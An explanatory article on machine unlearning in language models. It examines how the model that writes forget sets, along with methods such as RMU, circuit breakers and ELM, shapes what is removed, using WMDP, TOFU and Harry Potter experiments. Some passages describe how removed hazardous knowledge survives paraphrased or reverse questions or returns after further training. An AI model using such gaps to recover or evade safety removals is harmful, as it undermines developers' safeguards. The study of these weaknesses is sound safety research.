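# How the language model used to describe an unwanted concept shapes what gets removed

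## From a named concept to a set of examples

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it loses particular knowledge or abilities, without the expense of retraining it from scratch. Developers use it to remove copyrighted books, private data, and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. For similar purposes, they also train classifiers that check a language model's inputs or outputs and block anything banned, and they red-team their models, which means deliberately attacking them to find out where they misbehave.

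All of this work starts with the name of a concept, such as "biosecurity" or "hate speech". Most readers of a policy document will roughly know what the name means, but a training procedure needs example texts, usually thousands of them. Developers now often use a language model to collect or write these texts. That model is the generator, and the model that they then change, guard or test is the target model.

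A forget set is the collection of texts that specifies what an unlearning method should remove. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha and Allouah (2026) call the process of turning a request into this set "forget set curation". This is hard because someone may want a model to stop reproducing a song without knowing which documents, quotations and near-copies in a trillion-token corpus taught the model the words.

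### Where the generator makes choices

Between the name and the result lie a written definition, a set of examples, and a training or testing run.

For biosecurity, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote the definition by hand. They consulted outside experts, chose topics such as viral vectors and the reconstruction of viruses, and mostly left out defensive knowledge, because removing biosafety protocols would make the model less useful to people with good reasons to ask about them. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, built a pipeline that takes only a domain name, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write textbook chapters about it, and produces a set of 20,000 sentences. If a developer enters only the word "biosecurity", GPT-4o-mini's output determines what counts as biosecurity, including whether biosafety does.

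When the generator writes the examples, it also determines which facts and technical terms to include, how advanced the material is, and what style it's written in. It can't include information it lacks, and if its makers trained it to refuse dangerous requests, it may omit or water down the most dangerous material. The developer's intended scope is everything the developer wants to remove or block, whether or not any example shows it. This scope is always wider than the resulting list of examples. *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit with an ideal forget set that includes paraphrases and logical consequences of the unwanted statements, even ones that never appeared in the training data. The coverage gap is the part of the scope that no example represents.

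The examples are fixed before training starts, but a language model may be used again after training to write or grade the test. *Concept Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yamashita, Miura and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method in which a language model generates text to represent a concept, such as a person's name. The procedure trains the target model away from that text, and a language model then judges whether the concept is gone.

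### What "removed" means

In unlearning, "removed" ought to mean that the target model behaves like one that never saw the material. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", defines the standard as the model that developers would get by retraining on everything except the forget set. Under this definition, methods that merely make certain strings less likely, overwrite answers or train refusals are not unlearning. Practical methods often fall short of the standard, making knowledge unreachable by ordinary means without fully removing it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, notes that gradient-based methods do not guarantee complete removal, and Li and colleagues found that further training on cybersecurity text brought back the test performance that their own method had taken away.

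A classifier blocks the target model's output without changing the model's knowledge, so the model may well write a forbidden answer that the user never sees. Some developers define the restricted content in a constitution, a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, and generate training examples from it. The classifier learns what to block from these examples, so it may miss a kind of hate speech that none of them shows.

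In red-teaming, a language model writes inputs meant to make the target model fail. Developers then have to remove the failures this exposes, perhaps by retraining the model or adding a filter, and any failures that no input provoked remain.

### The unlearning objective and three methods

Unlearning has the most explicit mathematics of the three. Zhu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues give the same general objective, a forget loss plus a retain loss:

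$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\big[\ell_{\text{forget}}(x;\theta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\big[\ell_{\text{retain}}(x;\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the target model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\min_\theta$ means that the procedure searches for the weights that make the sum smallest. $D_f$ is the forget set, $D_r$ is the retain set, a collection of texts representing what the model should keep, and $x$ is one text from either set. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the texts. The loss $\ell_{\text{forget}}$ shrinks as the model gets worse at $x$, with "worse" defined by the method, while $\ell_{\text{retain}}$ grows when the model does badly on text it should still handle well. Most methods also multiply one of the terms by a coefficient to balance the two.

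The obvious forget loss is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by penalising the model whenever it correctly predicts the next word of a forget text. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, show why this can go wrong, using a line in which Harry introduces himself. Penalising the model for completing "my name is" with "Harry" mostly damages its understanding of the phrase "my name is". Later methods use more carefully chosen targets.

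Li and colleagues introduced RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which acts on activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. On forget texts, RMU pushes the activations at one layer towards $c\,\mathbf{u}$, a fixed random vector $\mathbf{u}$ scaled up by a constant $c$, which makes them hard for later layers to process. On retain texts, it keeps the activations near their original values. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still lists it among the most widely used unlearning methods.

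Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced Representation Rerouting in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. It trains the model until its activations on harmful text are at right angles to the original model's, rather than using a random target. It too keeps activations on retain texts close to their original values. Zou and colleagues note that results generally improve when the training texts match the domain to be disabled.

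ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) takes its training target from the model's own predictions. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) run each forget text through the original model twice, once after a prefix that describes the writer as an expert and once after a prefix that describes the writer as a novice. They train the edited model to favour words that are more likely after the novice prefix than after the expert one, shifting its probabilities by a factor of $\left(P(x \mid \text{novice})/P(x \mid \text{expert})\right)^{\eta}$, where $\eta$ sets the strength of the shift.

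### The standard tests

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li and colleagues describe 4,157 questions, and the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and the goal of unlearning is to lower the target model's score to about that level. MMLU uses the same format for general academic subjects, and the model's score on it should not change.

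RMU lowered the biosecurity score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 63.7% to 31.2%, and its MMLU score from 58.1% to 57.1%. The MMLU average can obscure a large loss in one subject. With the first release of the method, which Li and colleagues called CUT, the score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, no better than guessing. This is over-erasure, the loss of knowledge the model should have kept. Under-erasure is the opposite fault, where part of the unwanted concept remains.

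TOFU avoids the question of what a model already knows by having researchers teach it the facts first. They fine-tune the model on 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, then try to remove some of those facts. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confess What You Know* that this guarantees the forget set matches what the model knows. In real deletion requests it often doesn't, a problem they call forget-set misalignment. TOFU's fixed templates are also a weakness, because a model that has unlearned the template can still answer a paraphrase.

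### What expert collections cost

The questions in WMDP cost more than 200,000 dollars to develop, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. That figure is for the questions rather than the forget sets, although the two overlap for biosecurity, where the forget set consists of the PubMed papers from which the experts wrote their questions. The cybersecurity forget set depended partly on a language model's judgement. Li and colleagues searched GitHub for passages by keyword, had Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, rate each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed offensive content, and kept those that scored 9 or higher.

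Zhu and colleagues object that little of this work can be reused. Someone who wants to remove a new domain has to decide again which sources to trust and what to filter. Less careful curation can also damage the model's other abilities. When they ran RMU on the open model Mistral 7B with CTFTime, a cybersecurity forget set that other researchers had scraped and filtered more simply, accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 50.2% to 4.5%. With WMDP's own cybersecurity set, it stayed at 48.2%.

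Generating the examples with a language model saves the labour of expert collection, and it sometimes works as well. With RMU on Mistral, the expert biosecurity set and the one generated by GPT-4o-mini both lowered the WMDP score to 30.9%. On Llama 3 8B, the expert set lowered it to 27.8% and the generated set only to 49.2%, so Zhu and colleagues are a little generous in calling the two "comparable". Expert collections are still in use, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) takes its forget set from WMDP.

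### "Who's Harry Potter?"

Language models were used to prepare forget data before WMDP existed. In 2023 Eldan and Russinovich, both at Microsoft, tried to make Meta's Llama 2 7B forget the Harry Potter books. They wanted to train it on the original text paired with the continuations that a model without knowledge of the books would produce. To do this, they needed to know which expressions were specific to the books and what could replace them.

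"Who's Harry Potter? Approximate Unlearning in LLMs" used GPT-4 to list names and expressions peculiar to random passages of the books, each with a generic substitute. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Ron" became "Tom". The lists contained about 1,500 terms in total. After the terms in a passage were swapped, Llama 2 predicted each next word of the altered version and was then trained to make the same predictions on the original. After "Harry Potter studies", the model should continue as it would for a boy called Jon.

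A second ingredient was a copy of Llama 2 with extra training on the books, which showed the words that the books make likelier. The procedure marked those words down:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}\left(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v\right)$$

Here $v$ holds Llama 2's scores for every possible next word of the altered passage, and $v_{\text{reinforced}}$ holds the scores that the copy trained on the books gives for the original passage. ReLU keeps only the positive differences, and $\alpha$, set to 5, controls the size of the correction. The highest-scoring word became the training answer.

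After about an hour on one GPU, a score for familiarity with the books dropped from 0.290 to 0.007, while scores on general benchmarks fell by a few points at most. The method relied heavily on GPT-4's list. With the book-trained copy alone, it failed on prompts as basic as "Harry Potter's best friends are". If GPT-4 overlooked a term, the rest of the method therefore probably did little to remove it.

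GPT-4 already knew the books, and Eldan and Russinovich ask whether their technique would work as well without that knowledge, though preliminary experiments suggested that a model could still pick out the terms. They doubt that the method would extend easily to non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive names and more abstract ideas. They also warn that it may erase related material, such as the Wikipedia article on the books. The final model still named Hogwarts when asked for fictional schools. They suspected that this happened because their texts left out things like the merchandise and the theme park. GPT-4 also helped write the 300 test prompts and grade the answers, but its grading was so inaccurate that they checked the final model's answers by hand.

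Others who tried the released model reported problems. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) records it answering that no book series called "Harry Potter" exists. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) concluded that removing Harry Potter is harder than reported, and Gandikota and colleagues likewise found that the method did not fully eliminate the knowledge. Gaps in GPT-4's list may explain some of these results, but Eldan and Russinovich's ablations vary the method's components without testing a list from another source.

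### Telling the generator's effect from the others

The generator, the prompt, the unlearning algorithm and the judge can each affect how well unlearning works, and Zhu and colleagues' experiments give a rough idea of how much. Llama 3 8B started with a WMDP biosecurity score of 71.0%. GPT-4o-mini wrote two forget sets for it, one from a plain request for key facts and one from the textbook instructions. After RMU, the score was 71.2% with the first set and 49.2% with the second. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that GPT-4o-mini knew too little biology.

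The algorithm matters about as much. With the same key-facts set that did nothing under RMU, Representation Rerouting reached 67.2% and ELM 51.3%. (Each figure averages the three best settings from a search, so small differences mean little.)

Models used as judges also disagree about which examples are relevant. Zhu and colleagues asked a large Llama model and a large Qwen model which of two samples was more relevant to the target domain. Judging the same pool of cybersecurity texts, the Llama model preferred the textbook set to both WMDP's set and the key-facts set, while the Qwen model preferred both of those to the textbook set.

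Isolating the generator's effect requires changing only the model that writes the examples and keeping everything else the same. Zhu and colleagues did this in one further experiment, in which they gave GPT-4o-mini, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B the textbook instructions and used Representation Rerouting for the unlearning. By contrast, when Xu and colleagues compare their forget sets with the textbook sets, both the generator and the prompts change, so a better score could come from either.

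## Why the examples, and not the concept's name, decide what is removed

Gradient ascent and RMU use a forget set, a retain set and the target model's weights. The concept's name, such as "biosecurity", is not part of either objective, so the resulting model changes if a developer swaps the examples, but not if they only rename the concept.

Training affects a fact that no example mentions only as a side effect of training on the facts that the examples do mention. These side effects can be large, but they mostly occur when the unmentioned fact and a mentioned one depend on the model's weights in similar ways. A fact that the generator leaves out will probably remain in the target model if it has little in common with the facts included. Training on a fact that the target model never learned still changes the weights, although there is nothing to remove.

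Kim and colleagues treat both problems as forms of forget-set misalignment. In Under Unlearning, the forget set omits something the model has memorised, which can still leak afterwards. In Out-of-Knowledge Unlearning, the forget set contains things the model never learned, and training on them damages its other abilities. Their motivating case is a person who wants a model to forget their personal details but can't see which ones it memorised. A generator writing a forget set for another model similarly lacks access to what that model has memorised.

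### How one update reaches other facts

The gradient of a loss is a list with one number per weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Write $\mathcal{L}_D(\theta)$ for the model's average loss on a dataset $D$, which is high when the model gives the correct answers low probability, and $g_D$ for its gradient. One step of gradient ascent on a forget set $F$, with learning rate $\eta$, is

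$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, g_F$$

For a small step, the change in the loss on $D$ is roughly the inner product of $g_D$ with the change in the weights. This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion. Substituting the step above gives

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_F(D) = \mathcal{L}_D(\theta') - \mathcal{L}_D(\theta) \approx \langle g_D,\, \theta' - \theta\rangle = \eta\,\langle g_F, g_D\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results. If the total is positive, the update makes the model worse at $D$ too. If it's near zero, the update barely changes how well the model does on $D$. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had already used this kind of product to compare unlearning methods. Kim and colleagues use it to compare the facts in a forget set with the facts outside it.

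Gradient ascent tends to make a model worse at everything, so a rising loss on the omitted facts doesn't show that forgetting has spread to them. To correct for this, Kim and colleagues subtract the loss increase on retained facts, which have nothing to do with the request. This gives two measures, the targeted forgetting effect and the entity generalization effect:

$$E_{\text{tf}} \approx \eta\left(\lVert g_{\text{req}}\rVert^2 - \langle g_{\text{req}}, g_{\text{ret}}\rangle\right) \qquad E_{\text{eg}} \approx \eta\left(\langle g_{\text{req}}, g_{\text{om}}\rangle - \langle g_{\text{req}}, g_{\text{ret}}\rangle\right)$$

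The subscripts stand for requested, omitted and retained facts. $E_{\text{tf}}$ measures how much more the model forgets the requested facts than things in general, and $E_{\text{eg}}$ measures this for the omitted facts about the same person.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradient of its loss is (1, 0) for the requested facts, (0.1, 1) for the omitted facts and (0.1, 0.1) for the retained facts. A step of gradient ascent on the requested facts raises their loss by $\eta$ and the loss on both the omitted and the retained facts by $0.1\eta$. The loss on the omitted facts rises little because it depends mainly on the second weight, which the update does not change. So $E_{\text{tf}}$ is $0.9\eta$ and $E_{\text{eg}}$ is zero.

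If the omitted facts are also put into the forget set, in equal number, the forget gradient becomes the average of the two groups' gradients, (0.55, 0.5), and the loss on the formerly omitted facts rises by $0.555\eta$. The loss increase on the retained facts only goes from $0.1\eta$ to $0.105\eta$. In this example, leaving facts out of the forget set did almost nothing to protect the retained facts.

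### A controlled test with fictitious authors

To test this on a real model, Kim and colleagues took 20 of TOFU's fictitious authors and 15 question-and-answer pairs about each. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on ten of each author's pairs and put only five of those ten in the deletion request. Some requests included the remaining five pairs, which the model had never seen. They also trained the model on all 20 pairs about each of the other 180 authors and used these as the retained facts.

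They then ran gradient ascent twice, once with only the known, requested facts and once with the unknown facts added. The table shows the model's average probability for the correct answer.

| Facts | Before unlearning | Step 60, known facts only | Step 60, unknown facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known but omitted | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Retained (other fictitious authors) | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |
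| Real authors | 0.058 | 0.063 | 0.004 |

In the first run, the omitted facts declined almost exactly as much as facts about unrelated people. The small gap at step 60 isn't consistent, since at step 24 the omitted facts were slightly better preserved than the retained ones (0.901 against 0.888). $E_{\text{tf}}$ rose sharply during the run while $E_{\text{eg}}$ stayed near zero. The model had learned ten facts about a person, all tied to the same name, but the shared name did little to spread the forgetting from five of them to the other five.

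Adding the unknown facts caused very little extra forgetting and lowered the probability on retained facts from 0.658 to 0.412. The second forget set was twice as large, but retained facts had already fallen further in the second run by step 24, when the two runs had forgotten about the same amount. At that step, the probability on requested facts was 0.650 in the first run and 0.623 in the second, while the probability on retained facts was 0.888 and 0.744. A cleaner control would have added 100 more known facts instead of 100 unknown ones, but Kim and colleagues don't report one.

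The damage also looks milder on the other measure, ROUGE-L, which here is the share of the reference answer that the model's answer reproduces in order. On the retained facts, it was 0.640 after the first run and 0.609 after the second. The model had become much less confident in its answers but could still produce most of the text it produced before.

### Why unknown facts do damage

When the forget set mixes known and unknown facts, its gradient is a weighted average of the two, so the damage to retained facts splits into two parts:

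$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_F(\text{ret}) \approx \eta\left(\frac{n_k}{n}\langle g_{\text{known}}, g_{\text{ret}}\rangle + \frac{n_u}{n}\langle g_{\text{unknown}}, g_{\text{ret}}\rangle\right)$$

Here $n_k$ and $n_u$ are the numbers of known and unknown facts, and $n$ is their sum. In the two-weight example, if the unknown facts have the gradient (4, 4) and there are as many unknown facts as known ones, the damage to retained facts grows from $0.1\eta$ to $0.45\eta$. In the real model, Kim and colleagues found that the second inner product was much larger than the first throughout training.

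The form of the loss may be part of the reason. Wang and colleagues point out that the gradient of $\log p$ is $\nabla p / p$, so gradient ascent gives more weight to a token as its probability falls. The factor $\nabla p$ shrinks too, and the gradient with respect to the score that the model assigns to the correct token is $1 - p$. A memorised token with a probability of 0.995 therefore starts with a gradient of only 0.005, whereas a token with a probability of 0.05 starts with 0.95. Wang and colleagues were explaining why gradient ascent keeps lowering the probability of tokens that a model has already forgotten, so applying this to facts it never knew is an inference.

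*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a further problem, the "squeezing effect". When training lowers the probability of an answer that is already unlikely, nearly all the other answers also become less likely, and their probability moves to the answer that was already most likely. The less likely the suppressed answer was to begin with, the stronger the effect.

Kim and colleagues also checked three larger forget sets, which language models had written about the same 20 authors. In the worst set, 91% of the facts were ones the target model hadn't learned, and the loss on retained facts rose by 3.53 from a baseline of 0.45. A set with 68% such facts raised the loss by 0.31. The best set came from their own method, CONFS, which queries the target model to find which facts it has learned. In that set, 54% of the facts were ones the model hadn't learned, and the loss rose by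 0.11. The sets also differ in size and wording, so the facts the model hadn't learned may not account for the whole difference.

### More than one step

The inner-product formula describes a single small step, but a real run takes many, and the gradients change along the way. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and recompute the products at every step. They measured the probabilities in the table directly, so those values don't depend on the approximation.

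For a simpler model there is a proof that covers the whole run. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, consider linear regression, where the procedure deletes one data point $x_f$ by taking $T$ steps of gradient ascent. They compare the expected squared error on a retained point $x_q$ with the error of a model retrained without $x_f$. Up to a term that shrinks as the dataset grows, the excess is

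$$C\,\sigma^2\,(x_f \cdot x_q)^2$$

where $x_f \cdot x_q$ is the inner product of the two points and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the data. The factor $C$ depends on the deleted point, the learning rate and the number of steps, but not on $x_q$. The overlap is squared here because the errors on the two points are about as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign. The first-order effects cancel on average and the second-order ones remain. If the two points don't overlap at all, even a long run does almost no damage to the retained one.

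The pattern seems to carry over from linear regression to language models. When Dolgova and Stich made an image classifier forget the handwritten digit 9, accuracy fell most on the digits that the classifier represented most similarly to 9. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) likewise finds that language models degrade more on retained samples whose internal representations are closer to those of the forget set.

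### Choosing examples for songs and books

A forget set can also fail when the developer has the complete text they want to remove. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha and colleagues built a benchmark, CleanSlate, from 4,616 Billboard songs and 50 books. The aim is to stop a model from reciting particular works while preserving its ability to recite others and answer questions about all of them. They count a passage as extractable if the model, given 100 characters, assigns a probability of at least 0.001 to the exact next 100 characters.

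A typical request in CleanSlate names 50 works that the model can partly recite. Three procedures then search large training corpora for text that overlaps with those works. No language model writes the examples, so CleanSlate tests how the choice of examples matters but doesn't compare language models as example writers.

Jha and colleagues found lyrics from "Never Gonna Give You Up" in places as unlikely as a Python file, a news report about a flash mob and a restaurant review. A new song can also contain old text. About 20% of the words in The Weeknd's "Red Terror" are in passages of seven or more words that also appear in a corpus collected before the song's release, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

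Averaged over six models, the three procedures used with an unlearning method called SimNPO reduced the number of extractable passages by only 20.5% to 21.6% in the works requested for removal, and by 23.4% to 26.2% in other works. On Llama 3.1 8B, one procedure removed 28.9% of the extractable passages in the works requested for removal and 51.2% of those in other works.

Jha and colleagues then skipped the search and trained directly on the text of the requested works, including the passages used in the test. This removed 99.4% of the requested passages, but also 86.3% of the passages from other works. Average accuracy on six general benchmarks fell by 5.5 percentage points. The retain set was Wikipedia text with no other lyrics, which may have worsened the collateral loss but probably isn't the main cause. When *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) replaced closely related retain data with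 general Wikipedia text, scores on neighbouring knowledge fell only slightly, such as from 0.584 to 0.564.

How much is removed also depends on the unlearning method, so a low removal rate doesn't by itself show that the search procedures found the wrong text. On three of the models, the same forget sets from one search procedure removed 10.5% of the requested passages with SimNPO, 32.8% with RMU and 98.2% with UNDIAL. UNDIAL trains a model to imitate a copy of itself whose score for the correct next token has been lowered. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because UNDIAL had two passes over the data and SimNPO had one. UNDIAL also removed 83.5% of the passages from other works. The examples determine what a method can work on, but the method strongly affects how far the effect spreads.

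The forget sets also differed greatly in size. For the largest model, a search produced about 2,700 to 6,400 passages and the direct approach produced 67,323. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) controls for size in a different setting by comparing two forget sets of 236 examples each. One set included facts from which the model could infer the unwanted ones. With all five methods tested, that set improved forgetting by 0.033 to 0.167 on the study's effectiveness score but did more damage to nearby knowledge.

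### When a small sample is enough

The strongest evidence against worrying about omissions comes from Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*. They discarded a random 95% of WMDP's biosecurity forget set, ran RMU on the rest, and trained for longer to compensate. Zephyr-7B's score on the WMDP questions fell to 28.0%, versus 30.5% when the full set was used, and its MMLU score was less than a point lower. Even 1% of the set was enough with more than 70 passes over the data.

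Although omitted facts can survive, a model trained on only 5% of the forget set can still forget the rest, probably because the gradients overlap much more here. Biology papers share a lot of technical vocabulary, whereas one invented author's birthplace has little to do with the same author's prizes. Pal and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 to pick out the keywords from the reduced forget set, and training on those words alone reproduced most of the effect. They suspect that the benchmark's texts are highly redundant and that the result would weaken if the examples were independent of each other. Kim and colleagues study only facts about people and other named entities, so their finding may not extend to skills or long narratives.

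A random 5% sample also differs from a generated forget set. The random sample contains a little of everything, while a generator that refuses to discuss a subject, or lacks information about it, can omit the whole subject, including its keywords. A developer who relied on Pal and colleagues' result to justify a small generated forget set would be assuming that the generator's gaps are random. In some tests, the smaller sets also let the model recover the unwanted knowledge faster when the researchers later trained it on unrelated data.

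Studies that vary coverage for a single entity mostly agree with Kim and colleagues. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that forgetting improved for most of five methods as the forget set covered more of the target knowledge. *From Anchors to Supervision* finds that unlearning gets weaker as coverage drops, while neighbouring knowledge stays fairly stable. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) is an exception, because accuracy on the target fell to zero even with the lower-coverage set. Raising coverage to nearly 90% still helped, but by preserving more of the knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

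### Whether representation-based methods generalise further

A test in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that RMU does not disable a whole subject from a few examples, even though it acts on activations and not on particular answers. The WMDP results seem to support the opposite conclusion.

One experiment used two training sets to try to make Llama 3.2 3B forget 25 facts about the Challenger disaster. The simpler set contained only direct questions, such as how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. The richer set added reverse questions, such as which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and a more varied retain set. The tests used direct questions, reverse questions, and indirect questions that never named the disaster. A fact counted as remembered if the model recalled it in response to any version of the question.

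After RMU training on the direct questions, the model revealed only 4% of the facts when asked directly. Asking the indirect questions as well raised this to 80%, and the reverse questions alone revealed 100%. The richer training set hardly helped RMU, which still left 96% of the facts available through reverse questions, but it helped the other methods a great deal. With NPO, which treats the forget examples as answers to avoid, the share available through reverse questions fell from 92% to 0%. With GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, accuracy on the retained questions rose from 23.8% to 45.2%.

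Peleg and colleagues also noticed that RMU disrupted the model whenever "Challenger" appeared with a capital letter, even in a question about its spelling, but not when the word was in lower case. This fits Pal and colleagues' keyword result. RMU seems to generalise well to any text that shares the forget set's vocabulary, but poorly to questions that ask about the same fact in other words. If a generator repeats the concept's name in every example, RMU may therefore target the name and leave most of the facts intact.

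## The same instructions given to different generators

The examples in a forget set determine much of what an unlearning method removes, but different language models might write similar examples. Zhu and colleagues tested whether the choice of generator matters by giving three models the same textbook instructions in two domains, biosecurity and Harry Potter. In biosecurity, one target model lost nearly all of the tested knowledge with one generator's examples and less than half with another's. For Harry Potter, the choice of generator made almost no difference.

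### The textbook pipeline

The developer supplies a domain name, and a language model writes the text in three steps. The prompts describe it as a scholar with over 20 years of academic experience in the domain. It first names ten subdomains. For each subdomain, it then writes 20 bullet points for each of four audiences (elementary school, high school, undergraduate and PhD), for a total of 800. Finally, it writes five textbook chapters on every bullet point, or 4,000 chapters. Zhu and colleagues split these into sentences and keep the 20,000 longest as the forget set. The samples they print contain several sentences each, so the pieces may be closer to paragraphs.

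Each subdomain on the list gets 400 chapters, so a topic that fits none of them gets few or none. The prompts specify an "engaging, accessible, and age-appropriate" textbook, and half of the chapters are for schoolchildren. The instructions include no request for dangerous detail. Keeping the longest sentences probably shifts the final set back towards the university-level chapters, though Zhu and colleagues don't report the proportions.

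In the generator experiment, Representation Rerouting ran for 100 or 200 steps with eight texts per step, so each run used at most 1,600 of the 20,000 texts. A single passage with unusual technical detail therefore has little chance of affecting the outcome, and the generator's typical output matters far more.

### Three generators and two target models

Zhu and colleagues ran the whole pipeline with each of three generators, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They then used each resulting set of text for unlearning in both Mistral and Llama 3, so in two of the six pairings a model had written the text for its own unlearning. They measured forgetting with WMDP's biology questions.

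Because guessing scores 25% on these questions, the raw score understates how much a model has lost. Mistral fell from 67.5% to 27.2% after training on its own text. The share of its above-chance accuracy that survived is

$$\frac{0.272 - 0.25}{0.675 - 0.25} = \frac{0.022}{0.425} \approx 5\%$$

The table gives the same figure for all six pairings. "General ability" is the average percentage change on MMLU, GSM8K (grade-school math) and TriviaQA.

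| Target model | Generator | WMDP biology before | WMDP biology after | Above-chance accuracy left | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral | 67.5% | 27.2% | 5% | −1.7% |
| Mistral | GPT-4o-mini | 67.5% | 31.8% | 16% | −9.9% |
| Mistral | Llama 3 | 67.5% | 49.4% | 57% | −1.4% |
| Llama 3 | GPT-4o-mini | 71.0% | 37.7% | 28% | −4.1% |
| Llama 3 | Mistral | 71.0% | 44.7% | 43% | −0.9% |
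| Llama 3 | Llama 3 | 71.0% | 53.1% | 61% | +0.1% |

The text Llama 3 generated left more than half of the tested knowledge in place in both target models, including Llama 3 itself. A developer who had tried only that text might well have concluded that Representation Rerouting doesn't work. Mistral's text, used on Mistral, did about as well as WMDP's expert-collected papers, which brought the score down to 28.0%. On Llama 3, the expert papers brought the score down to 29.2%, and no generator's text came close to that.

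The best generator also depends on the target model. Mistral's text removed the most from Mistral, and GPT-4o-mini's removed the most from Llama 3. If only the quality of the biology text mattered, the same generator should have come first both times.

The generators also differed in their side effects. GPT-4o-mini's text lowered Mistral's score on MMLU's college biology questions from 72.9% to 56.7%. Mistral's own text removed more of the WMDP knowledge but left the college biology score higher, at 66.7%.

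Harder training probably wouldn't have made Llama 3's text do much more damage, given how Zhu and colleagues chose their settings. They tried several learning rates, two training lengths and four random samples of each forget set, then averaged the three runs with the best balance of forgetting and general ability. If another run had used Llama 3's text to bring Mistral down to 31.8%, the level that GPT-4o-mini's text reached, it would have beaten the average of the chosen runs by their scoring unless Mistral lost more than about 27% of its general ability.

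### How the scoring works

Zhu and colleagues call this balance "unlearning utility":

$$\mathcal{U} = -0.5\,S_f + 0.5\,S_r$$

Here $S_f$ is the percentage change in accuracy on the questions that the model should fail, and $S_r$ is the change in general ability. For Mistral with its own text, $S_f$ is (27.2 − 67.5)/67.5, or −59.7%. The model's scores changed by −4.0% on GSM8K, +1.6% on TriviaQA and −3.0% on MMLU, which average to −1.8%. So

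$$\mathcal{U} \approx 0.5 \times 59.7 - 0.5 \times 1.8 = 28.95$$

Text from GPT-4o-mini scores 21.52 on the same model, and text from Llama 3 scores 12.68. If Mistral had dropped to guessing and lost no general ability, the score would have been about 31.5.

The utility formula counts a fall in accuracy below 25%, the level expected from guessing, as further progress. The highest possible score also depends on the model's starting accuracy. Mistral starts at 41.5% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, so lowering it to 25% with no damage would score 19.9. One forget set scored 22.13 by lowering accuracy to 23.0%. Utility scores from different domains are therefore hard to compare.

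The equal weights are also a choice, but they have little effect on the ranking of generators. On Llama 3, GPT-4o-mini's text scores higher than Mistral's unless forgetting gets less than about a quarter of the weight.

### Harry Potter

For Harry Potter, the scores with GPT-4o-mini, Mistral and Llama 3 as generators were 32.62, 32.36 and 32.33 with Mistral as the target model, and 33.41, 34.06 and 33.95 with Llama 3 as the target. These questions also have four options, and the target model ended up between 24.1% and 25.5% in five of the six pairings.

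The remaining pairing, GPT-4o-mini's text on Mistral, has a listed accuracy of 27.1%. That row is identical to the one Zhu and colleagues give for excerpts from the novels, so it's probably a copying error. The pairing's utility score differs from the excerpts' score and is close to the maximum.

Llama 3 can evidently follow the textbook instructions and produce a forget set that works, so the problem with its biosecurity text had something to do with the subject.

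However, the Harry Potter test could not show a difference between generators, because nearly every pairing reached the level of guessing. A weaker unlearning method might have shown one. With ELM, GPT-4o-mini's Harry Potter text left Mistral at 36.0%, so another generator could have done better or worse. Harry Potter is also an easy subject, because almost any passage about it contains names that appear in the test questions, whereas a passage about biosecurity can easily omit the technical terms in WMDP's questions.

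### Why Llama 3's biosecurity text removed so little

Zhu and colleagues mention that Llama 3 did worse with its own biosecurity text, but they don't investigate why. Llama 3 may have refused some of the requests, softened the sensitive parts, lacked sufficient knowledge of biology, or written in a style that didn't suit the method.

Lack of knowledge seems the least likely explanation. Before unlearning, Llama 3 scored higher than Mistral on WMDP's biology questions (71.0% against 67.5%), college biology (74.3% against 72.9%) and college medicine (63.0% against 57.8%), yet Mistral's text removed more from both target models. These scores are evidence against the explanation but don't rule it out, because picking the right answer out of four is easier than recalling it while writing a chapter.

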